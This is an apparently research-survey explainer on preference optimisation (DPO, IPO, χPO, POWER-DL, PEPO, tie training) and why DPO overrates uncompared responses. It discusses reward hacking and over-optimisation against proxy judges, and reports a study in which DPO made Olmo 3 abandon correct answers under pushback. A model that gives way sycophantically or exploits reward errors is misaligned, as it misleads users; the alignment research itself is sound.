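DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their reward and the source of their responses, so comparing them directly can't show which difference causes any gap in performance. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed mainly the source of the responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, and used the IPO loss throughout. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, and the online version trained on responses sampled from the current policy. A preference model trained on the same fixed dataset labelled those samples, so the online version had no additional human judgements.

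Both versions improved and then declined on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The online version generally did better at the same KL divergence and peaked higher on every dataset, though only slightly on two of them. The setup favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled its results over many settings but used one fixed setting for online training.

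Neither the wider variety of online responses nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. The gap persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own output.

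Nguyen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the source of the responses could matter so much. Let $h$ again be the margin divided by $\beta$. Near the start of training, both the DPO and the IPO loss are approximately a term that rewards a larger $h$ plus a multiple of $h^2$, and the second term is the implicit penalty. If the two responses are independent samples from the current policy, the average gradient of $\tfrac12 h^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the true KL penalty. If they are samples from the reference policy, it is

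$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\Big] + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the second part lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers it more the further the policy has moved. The first part restrains the policy only on responses that the reference would give. The term therefore restrains the policy when responses are newly sampled from it, but moves probability away from the responses in the dataset when they were collected earlier.

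### Why sampling reduces the need for coverage

Song and colleagues ask how much of the space of responses the data must cover. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the pairs. For DPO, their condition is global coverage: there must be a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

For any response $y$, there is a policy that always gives $y$, so the reference policy must give every response with a probability of at least $1/C$. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied reward on responses from the reference policy.

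If the reference policy never gives some response, correct reward margins don't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid it. Suppose the reference gives only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.01 for both. The margin between them is exactly right, but at $\beta = 0.1$ each has only $e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$ of its ideal probability. The other 10% goes to $y_3$, which appears in no comparison. If the error is 0.1, 63% goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference never gives $y_3$.

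Two-stage training avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. Developers often enforce such a limit by clipping the scores. No policy's average score can then exceed the reference policy's by more than $2R$. The best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in average score, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The data only need to cover responses that policies within this distance could give often. The policy has to generate responses during training so that the penalty applies to them, but people don't have to label them.

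Neither guarantee is strong if taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the reference must assign some of them a probability below $10^{-469}$, which makes $C$ enormous. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for two-stage training can also be very large, because a modest KL divergence still allows a huge ratio on individual responses.

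Similarities between responses reduce the need for coverage. In another of their examples, the policy scores each response from two features, with values (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. Suppose people compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$ and prefer $y_2$. If the three start out equally likely and training changes the feature weights by −1 and +1, their probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response, $y_2$, has lost probability to $y_3$, which nobody compared. DPO has generalised correctly if $y_3$ is the best response. Otherwise, this update is an example of the failure described in this argument.

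This argument is consistent with the finding of Tang and colleagues that wider coverage didn't explain the advantage of online training. A more varied fixed dataset adds labels, but training on it still doesn't involve measuring the KL divergence on the current policy's responses, which is the part of two-stage training that the proof relies on. Song and colleagues found that adding a penalty on this divergence to DPO, without any new labels, kept the policy closer to the reference and raised its win rate.

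### Which errors does a separate reward model remove?

In DPO, a response that was never compared can gain probability only because the compared responses lost it, even when no response has been misjudged. Using a separate reward model and sampling responses during training removes this kind of drift.

A separate reward model can still misjudge unfamiliar responses, as the accuracy of 58% on unsupported responses illustrates. The errors are then in the reward model's scores instead of the policy's probabilities, and reinforcement learning can exploit them. Whether they do harm depends on $\beta$ and on how likely the response was under the reference policy. In the medicines example, a reward model that overrated the invented answer C led to a policy that gave C 93% of the time, because the reference already gave it often. If the reference gave C once in a million times and split the rest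 evenly between A and B, the same mistake would leave C at 0.003% at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would still give C almost every time.

Errors in the labels affect both methods because both learn from the same comparisons. Policies trained with separate reward models also write longer answers that are not necessarily better, which Park and colleagues attribute to the same bias towards length in the preference data. But a developer can check a separate reward model for this bias before training a policy on it, by comparing its scores for short and long answers of equal quality.

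## Which changes to training reduce it, and at what cost?

Most proposed fixes keep DPO's single training stage and change its loss, the weight on each pair, or the source of the responses. How well they can work depends on why DPO overrates responses that nobody compared. The data may contain too little information to avoid the error, or DPO may use the data poorly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* considers both explanations and attributes much of the error to the algorithm.

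In the medicines example, no comparison involved C, so no method can learn C's reward from the data. A method can still avoid giving C by favouring responses that the data support and treating the rest as if they were bad. This principle, called pessimism, comes from research on learning policies from fixed sets of recorded data.

Pessimism changes how much the data have to cover. For a policy $\pi$, define the coverage coefficient

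$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference rarely gives. If the reference policy generated the pairs, the number of comparisons DPO needs depends on the largest coefficient of any policy it could learn. For a pessimistic method, the number depends only on the coefficient of the policy it has to match. Such a method can therefore perform as well as a good policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover almost nothing else.

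The information is missing in two situations. If the best response is absent from the data, a pessimistic method won't find it. The same paper proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model or something like it.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Suppose a reward estimate is wrong by $e(y)$ on response $y$. Training on the reference policy's responses keeps the average of $e^2$ small on those responses, but the harm depends on the error on the trained policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality links the two:

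$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

$C^\pi$ measures how far the reward's accuracy carries over to the new policy. Up to a constant, it is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so it can stay small while $C^\pi$ becomes very large.

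For example, suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 100,000 times, and the estimated reward wrongly scores it 1 higher than every other response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the bad response 18% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 1.6, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1,600. If the penalty is instead the sum of the two divergences, the best policy gives the bad response 0.009% of the time.

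Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) builds this combined penalty into DPO by changing one function in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_\theta(y_w)) - \beta\phi(\rho_\theta(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(z) = z + \ln z$$

χPO uses $\phi(z) = z + \ln z$ where DPO uses $\ln z$, and it clips the margin to within twice the range of possible rewards. Because of the extra $z$, scaling down the probabilities of both responses by the same factor now changes the loss. The A-heavy and C-heavy policies had the same DPO loss of 0.154, but at $\beta = 1$ their χPO losses are 0.039 and 0.078, so the policy that gives the correct answer more often now has the lower loss.

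The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. The reference policy must have generated the pairs, the network must be able to represent the ideal policy, and the implied rewards must stay within a fixed range for all responses, compared or not. The guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption, as the earlier example shows. That policy gives A a probability of 0.001, B 0.000001 and C nearly all the rest, and its margin between A and B is 6.9. If the true rewards span a range of 2, the loss clips this margin to 4, the best value it can have. The disastrous policy therefore minimises the χPO loss too. The last assumption excludes this policy because its implied reward for C is more than 10 above that for A, but clipping the margins of labelled pairs doesn't enforce the assumption.

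Tuning $\beta$ in DPO can't always replace the stronger penalty. The paper constructs a problem with two prompts. On the first, a rare response is bad but is quite often missing from the data, which then don't rule out that it is the best. On the second, a common response is slightly better than the rest. DPO can move to the rare response on the first prompt if $\beta$ is small, and it stays too close to the reference on the second if $\beta$ is larger. Its shortfall shrinks only like $1/\ln n$ with $n$ comparisons, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, halving the shortfall would take about 4,000 in total for χPO but a million for DPO.

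The experiments used the Reddit summaries, with three training runs per setting. The table gives win rates.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO does no better than DPO when each uses its best setting, since the difference of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. Its advantage is that it declines less under bad settings, though it still got worse over four passes at $\beta = 0.05$. The drawback is that χPO moves more slowly towards rare responses that are good, because its loss limits movement towards rare responses whether they are good or bad.

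### Caution about rarely compared responses

Developers often train on pairs that other models wrote, which breaks χPO's assumption about where the pairs come from. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) studies this case and distinguishes two errors, both caused by luck in small samples. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that appears in few comparisons happens to win and gains too much probability. In Type II, a good response that appears in few comparisons happens to lose, and the policy loses a behavior that was already good.

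Type I and Type II errors can each provably happen with only three possible responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, DPO, IPO and SimPO lose more than 0.15 of average reward to Type I errors at least 10% of the time, even though the best response makes up most of the data and the best policy is close to the reference. χPO fails in the same way when $\beta$ is at most 1/3. In a matching example for Type II errors, DPO, SimPO and DPO with an added supervised term can lose more than 0.1, as can χPO and IPO when their penalty setting is at most 1.

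The two errors require opposite remedies. Avoiding Type I means distrusting a rarely compared response, while avoiding Type II means continuing to give that response if the starting policy did. The data doesn't show whether a response won by luck or on merit, so a developer has to decide how far to trust the starting policy.

Their method, POWER, addresses Type I. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the labels reasonably well, and it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The practical loss is

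$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+1}{|y_w|} - \tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l)+1}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big) + \eta\beta\,\tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\eta$ sets the strength of the last term, which keeps the chosen responses likely. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example but loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example.

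For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels, which gives POWER-DL. Take a pair with a single label, and let $d$ be the log-odds that the policy gives the chosen response over the rejected one. The label $l$ starts at 1, and each step moves it a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards $\sigma(d)$, the preference that the policy already implies. The push on $d$ is proportional to $l - \sigma(d)$, so it fades as the two converge. If $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the pair's share of all comparisons, their equations for continuous training imply that

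$$d + \frac{\alpha\mu}{\gamma}\,l$$

stays constant. The log-odds can therefore rise by at most $\alpha\mu/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.1, a policy that starts at even odds stops at $d = 0.05$, and if it is 10, the policy stops at 1.63. Under DPO, the same label would push $d$ up forever.

This rule separates common pairs from rare ones only if some pairs recur. In language data nearly every pair appears once, so $\mu$ is about the same for all of them. The labels can then differ only because the network fits some pairs faster than others. Pairs it fits quickly keep labels near 1, while labels fall for pairs it fits slowly. That may help with wrong labels, but it isn't quite the mechanism in the theorem.

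In tests with Llama-3-8B, dynamic labels raised POWER's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The combination, POWER-DL, beat DPO by 4.5 to 13 points. Part of this lead may come from dividing by length, since SimPO does that too and beat DPO in three of the four settings. POWER-DL kept or improved the models' mathematics scores, which SimPO sometimes lowered. However, POWER-DL adds two settings, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, whose best values depend on how good the starting policy is compared with the data.

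### Agreement among several policies

Another way to detect poorly supported responses is to train several policies on different data and see where they disagree. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PEPO, which splits the pairs into $L$ equal parts and trains one policy on each. Each policy minimises $-\log\sigma(\text{margin}+\lambda)$, where the small positive $\lambda$ reduces the margin needed to fit each label. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt.

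Suppose one policy gives a good answer 39% of the time, one invention 60% and another invention 1%, and a second policy has the probabilities of the two inventions swapped. The minimum values are 39%, 1% and 1%, which rescale to give a combined policy that chooses the good answer 95% of the time. Combining the policies would not have helped if both had moved their probability to the same invention. That is a real possibility, because all the policies start from the same model and lost probability tends to go to responses that were already likely. Similarly, Fisch and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward model checkpoints from a single run gave no gain.

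PEPO can be used without knowing how the responses were produced. Barla and colleagues illustrate this advantage with an example in which there are three actions, the reference policy takes a poor one 99.95% of the time, and the data mostly contain the best one. χPO treats the best action as uncertain because the reference policy rarely takes it, so it stays with a poor one, while PEPO finds the best action.

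The proof covers only problems where the prompts and responses could be listed in a table, and it requires

$$L \ge \tfrac{7}{2}\ln\big(|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2/\delta\big)$$

for $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses and a failure probability of $\delta$. With the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, this comes to more than 7,500 policies. The experiments used two to four.

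On UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, with only two policies for the two 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Splitting the data among more policies made the results worse on two of the models, because each policy trained on less of it.

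PEPO shifts most of the computational burden from training to use. Four policies trained in parallel took 0.9 hours per pass, against 3.6 hours for one policy on all the data, and they need little extra memory because they share most of their weights. But every answer requires all the policies. One evaluation took about 80 hours with exact sampling from the combined policy and 1.25 hours with an approximation that takes the minimum at each token. The result is also not a single model, so a developer can't easily train it further.

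### Keeping the chosen responses likely

A simpler fix is to add ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

In the medicines example, $-\log\pi_\theta$ for A is 0.51 under the A-heavy policy and 1.20 under the C-heavy one, so the added term breaks the tie in favour of the correct answer. DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference.

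The supervised term can also be derived from a pessimistic objective, which seeks the policy that does best under the worst reward compatible with the data. The derivation swaps the order of the maximisation over policies and the minimisation over rewards. This is valid when the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible rewards is also possible. The set of rewards a neural network can represent isn't convex. In the two-prompt problem described above, the supervised term makes no difference, because the good and bad policies give the observed responses the same likelihood.

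Both anchors hinder training when probability ought to move from the chosen response to a better one that nobody compared. The supervised term also trains the policy to copy the labeller's choice at full strength, even if only 70% of people would agree with it. How much the term helps depends on the data, as it did with clean and flipped labels on the three-legged ant. When Alfano and colleagues added it to SimPO, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter language model rose from 27.5% to 35.1% on one dataset and fell from 30.6% to 30.3% on another.

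The losses that did best on the ant kept widening the margin but did poorly on language models, perhaps because text data are sparser. Alfano and colleagues also mention another possible explanation: their search used the losses only on log-probabilities between about −14 and −8, and the loss curves are irregular outside that range. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a log-probability of −139. The poor results may therefore be only weak evidence against wide margins.

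A more direct test raised the margin that SimPO requires from 0 to 10. The win rate rose from 30.5% to 33.6% on one dataset and stayed at about 27.5% on the other. Alfano and colleagues then designed a loss that starts as supervised training and gradually turns into SimPO. Its best version had a higher win rate than DPO on all three combinations of model and data, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. After adjustment for length, it led by about one point on two of them and trailed by 1.9 points on the third. Wide margins seem less harmful when something else keeps the chosen response likely.

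### Reweighting old pairs

DPO's implicit penalty works properly only when the responses come from the current policy. Importance sampling is a standard way to correct for using samples from a different distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues apply it by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by

$$w = \min\big\{\rho_\theta(y_w)\,\rho_\theta(y_l),\ \epsilon\big\}$$

Here $w$ is how much more likely the current policy is than the reference to produce both responses, capped at $\epsilon$. Training has to hold $w$ constant when it computes the gradient, as in the paper's theorem. Otherwise it could lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

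All weights start at 1. Under the C-heavy policy, the weight on the pair A and B is $0.857 \times 0.143 = 0.12$. As A and B lose probability, the pair has less influence and the drift slows. The method can't push C back down, because C isn't in any pair.

In the summarisation experiment at $\beta = 0.01$, only χPO and the importance-sampled version avoided the late decline. The importance-sampled version's KL divergence levelled off at about 30, similar to the effect of early stopping. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its win rate against the chosen responses, with GPT-4 as judge, was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

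The method adds negligible computation, but it discards data. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the response's ratio falls to 0.006. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the ratios shrank throughout training, leaving fewer and fewer pairs with any effect. Some of the discarded pairs may still have been useful.

### Changing beta or the reference during training

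Other methods adjust the KL penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses a separate $\beta$ for each pair. The method estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if it had trained with a slightly smaller or slightly larger $\beta$. It does this by combining the next-token scores of the policy and the reference, so it needs no further runs of either. If the separation improves steadily as $\beta$ falls, the pair's loss uses $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, and if it improves steadily as $\beta$ rises, the loss uses $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise $\beta$ stays the same. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

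With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.3% for DPO. The scores for DPO and the other methods in that comparison come from another group's report. Lee and colleagues also ran their own test of ε-DPO and DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, using a 2-billion-parameter model at four values of $\beta$, and ε-DPO had the higher best win rate.

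ε-DPO probably doesn't target overrated responses. Lee and colleagues describe it as relaxing the penalty, and a larger $\varepsilon$ made the KL divergence grow faster. It is also unclear which pairs should have their penalty relaxed. An earlier method, β-DPO, gives a larger $\beta$ to pairs with large margins, whereas ε-DPO tends to give it to pairs with small ones. Both methods reportedly scored better than DPO, so we can't tell from the scores which rule is right.

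TR-DPO updates the reference policy at intervals during training, either replacing it with the current policy or blending the two. The rationale is that DPO's loss becomes nearly flat once margins are large, and a new reference resets them to zero. But training then pushes on every pair as strongly as it did at the start. If the C-heavy policy became the reference, its 65% probability of the invented answer would no longer count as a departure, and another margin of 1.79 would raise the odds of A over B from 6:1 to 36:1. In tests by Lee and colleagues, TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same divergence.

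### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to sample new pairs of responses from the policy during training, $y_w, y_l \sim \pi_\theta$, have people compare them, and apply the same DPO loss. Responses that the policy overproduces then appear in more comparisons. In the medicines example, two samples pair A with C 21% of the time under the reference policy and 39% of the time under the C-heavy policy. People would choose A in 88% of those pairs.

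Online training is the only fix here that supplies the missing information, but it needs preference labels while training is under way, and human labels are expensive. Most online experiments therefore use a learned reward or preference model as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a developer must then train the judge and keep generating text, which brings back much of the work of the two-stage method.

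It also reintroduces the judge's errors. If the judge favors made-up answers that sound confident, comparing A with C more often will raise C's probability faster. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, which used a fixed preference model as the judge, performance eventually declined even with online training.

A compromise that takes less compute is to sample once from the starting policy, before training begins. Rashidinejad and Tian did this in half of their settings, generating five or ten responses to each prompt and keeping the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The pairs then match the reference policy, but they can't show what the policy starts to do later in training.

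### Stopping early

Stopping training before quality falls requires no change to the loss and works with any method, but it is hard to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues tracked DPO's loss on held-out pairs alongside its win rate, and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best and that higher held-out loss tended to go with better win rates.

Held-out loss can rise while the policy still ranks the responses correctly and its writing is still improving, because the loss penalizes overconfidence. It also doesn't measure the quality of new responses the policy has begun to give, since the held-out pairs contain no examples of them.

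A reliable stopping rule has to be based on the quality of the policy's own outputs. Having people judge every checkpoint is slow, and it takes about 2,500 comparisons to bring the standard error of a win rate down to one percentage point. An automatic judge is cheaper, but choosing the checkpoint it scores highest also optimises against a proxy. Early stopping also ends training at the same point for all prompts, although the policy may need more training on some when its outputs on others have already begun to get worse.

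### Which methods have met on equal terms?

χPO and the supervised term appear as baselines in several studies, which makes it possible to compare them under different conditions. The win rates below use different judges and opponents, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The last column is the method that the study itself proposes.

| Study and data | DPO | DPO with supervised term | χPO | Study's own method |
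|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and Tian, HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| The same, starting model's responses | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| The same, starting model's responses | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 49.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Anthropic dialogues | 71.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
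| Nguyen and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| Barla and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama | – | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Barla and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Mistral | – | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

The study's own method comes first in seven of the eight rows, which is common when researchers know their own method best. The two older fixes do not reliably beat DPO. In Rashidinejad and Tian's results, χPO falls 7 to 9 points behind DPO on existing responses but matches or slightly beats it on the starting model's own. This fits χPO's assumption about where the pairs come from, though the starting models also differ between those settings. On UltraFeedback, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that χPO led even though other models had written the responses.

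None of the three studies compares POWER-DL, importance sampling and PEPO with one another or includes a two-stage method. The studies also measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues plot quality against KL divergence at several values of $\beta$, which shows over-optimization directly. Rashidinejad and Tian report final benchmark scores, which could improve for other reasons. Barla and colleagues compare each method at its best pass through the data, which they chose using the win rate itself, and they compare two or three policies working together with a single policy.

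## How does this failure limit alignment by human preferences?

How much this failure matters in practice depends on how developers use DPO. In the training recipes they published in 2025 and 2026, DPO is one stage among several. The best documented recipe is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models. Its reasoning models were trained with supervised learning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, supplies the reward. *Olmo 3* reports consistent gains at all three stages, and larger gains from reinforcement learning when it followed DPO than when it directly followed supervised training.

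Lambert describes the first four recipes in this table, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the fifth.

| Model | How the recipe uses DPO |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | On reasoning traces, after supervised training |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | On reasoning traces, after supervised training and before reinforcement learning |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Normalised for length, on partly fresh responses, before reinforcement learning |
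| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Combined with a second offline loss, on responses that a reward model scored |
| Instella-MoE (September 2026) | On Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, after supervised training |

Normalising for length counters the drift towards long answers, and fresh responses keep the pairs closer to what the policy produces. DPO plays a smaller role at the frontier, Lambert hypothesises, because most labs have the engineers to run other methods with higher peak performance. He thinks DPO works best in recipes that draw their training data from many teacher models.

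### Behaviour that nobody compared

The policy's behaviour in situations unlike those in the preference pairs depends on the model it started from and on how the training generalises, so it is not easy to predict from the pairs.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 abandons a correct answer when challenged. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then responded with one of eleven challenges, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% of the time after DPO. The later reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

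The preference data contain almost no examples of this situation. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn. In 11 of those, the user corrects a fact, and both the chosen and the rejected response do what the user asks.

The cause seems to be where the responses came from. In about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen response and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected one. This recipe, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two. But the large model is also 22.5 times as likely to give in to pushback. If one model wrote every chosen response and another every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

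$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. That reward favours everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one, including habits that never show up in the data.

Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the models. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log of the ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much, so most of the effect comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

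Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a developer who read the pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The result of preference training also depends on the starting model. In the refusal experiment described earlier, the responses that gained probability were ones the models already gave fairly often. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes work by Tice and colleagues in which training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI, before any preference training, made models behave worse. Documents about aligned AI may make them behave better. Preference pairs that don't cover a behaviour don't directly train the model to change that behaviour, for better or worse.

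### Features that merely accompany quality

Sycophancy after neutral training is one case of a more general problem. In preference data, good responses tend to share features that don't make them good. They may be longer, more polite or more confident. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call these features spurious and ask when DPO gives them weight.

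They analyse a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The margin on a pair is then $w\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ lists the differences in features between the chosen and the rejected response and $w$ holds the weights that training has added. When margins are small, the best-fitting weights solve

$$\Sigma\,w = 2\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$$

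A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Chosen responses may have more of it on average, so that its entry in $\mu$ isn't zero, or it may be correlated with a feature that matters, so that some of that feature's weight is assigned to it. Moya and colleagues prove that in either case the weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the two effects happen to cancel. More data from the same source don't help, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ depend on the source, not the sample size. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives a similar result for recommendation systems.

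Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, state the conclusion more strongly. They write that DPO and RLHF make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. (In RLHF, the result applies to the reward model.)

An invented example suggests that this is too strong. Suppose that in every pair one answer is more correct, that the more correct answer is also the longer one 80% of the time, and that 70% of people prefer the more correct answer whatever its length. Each difference counts as +1 if it favours the chosen answer and −1 if it favours the rejected one. If the policy can always tell which answer is more correct, the equations are

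$$w_{\text{correct}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{length}} = 0.8, \qquad 0.6\,w_{\text{correct}} + w_{\text{length}} = 0.48$$

and the weight on length is exactly zero. The two effects cancel, and they always do when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can read everything that people care about. That is the model DPO assumes, so the exception is hardly exotic.

Now suppose the policy can identify the more correct answer only 80% of the time. The right-hand sides both become 0.48, the 0.6 becomes 0.36, and both weights are 0.35. Length now has as much weight as correctness, although no labeller cared about it. Because the policy can't detect correctness reliably, length is useful evidence of it until the correlation breaks. This is surely the more realistic case. Delta learning is another such case, since the labels depend on which model wrote the response, and style can be better evidence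 of that than quality is.

Even in the first case, length gains weight from the first training step and loses it only as training converges, so a short run would end with some of that weight remaining.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, and labelling them at random. The loss stays the same. If a tie has a margin of 1 because the policy favours longer answers, a label for the longer answer has a gradient weight of 0.27 and a label for the shorter one has 0.73, so on average training pushes the margin towards zero. Because the two responses are equally good, the margin can shrink only if the policy gives less weight to their other differences.

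Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\ln\sigma(-m) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(m)\big) + \ln 2$$

Guo, Li and Chen found this same regulariser in the DPO loss, where it applies only to the labelled pairs. Tie training extends it to pairs where people have no preference. In the example with the imperfect policy, if half of the training set were ties that differ only in length, the weight on length would fall from 0.35 to 0.16 and the weight on correctness would rise to 0.42.

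To test the idea, they trained a small neural network on features that had been mixed together so that it couldn't easily separate the spurious ones. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between two hotels. The better hotel depended on things like price, distance and star rating. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees made no difference, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. Ties are "informative" when the irrelevant details differ a great deal.

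| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the ordinary pairs, so the tie-trained models had more training data. The extra data probably doesn't explain the gain, because the two kinds of tie added the same amount and had quite different effects.

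The hotel test is favourable in other respects. The researchers wrote the formula for a hotel's value, so they could calculate which options were nearly tied. The model also only had to pick one of two options, so little probability could move to a response that nobody had compared. Tie training may therefore correct a policy's values without stopping likelihood displacement, and nobody has tested it on that problem.

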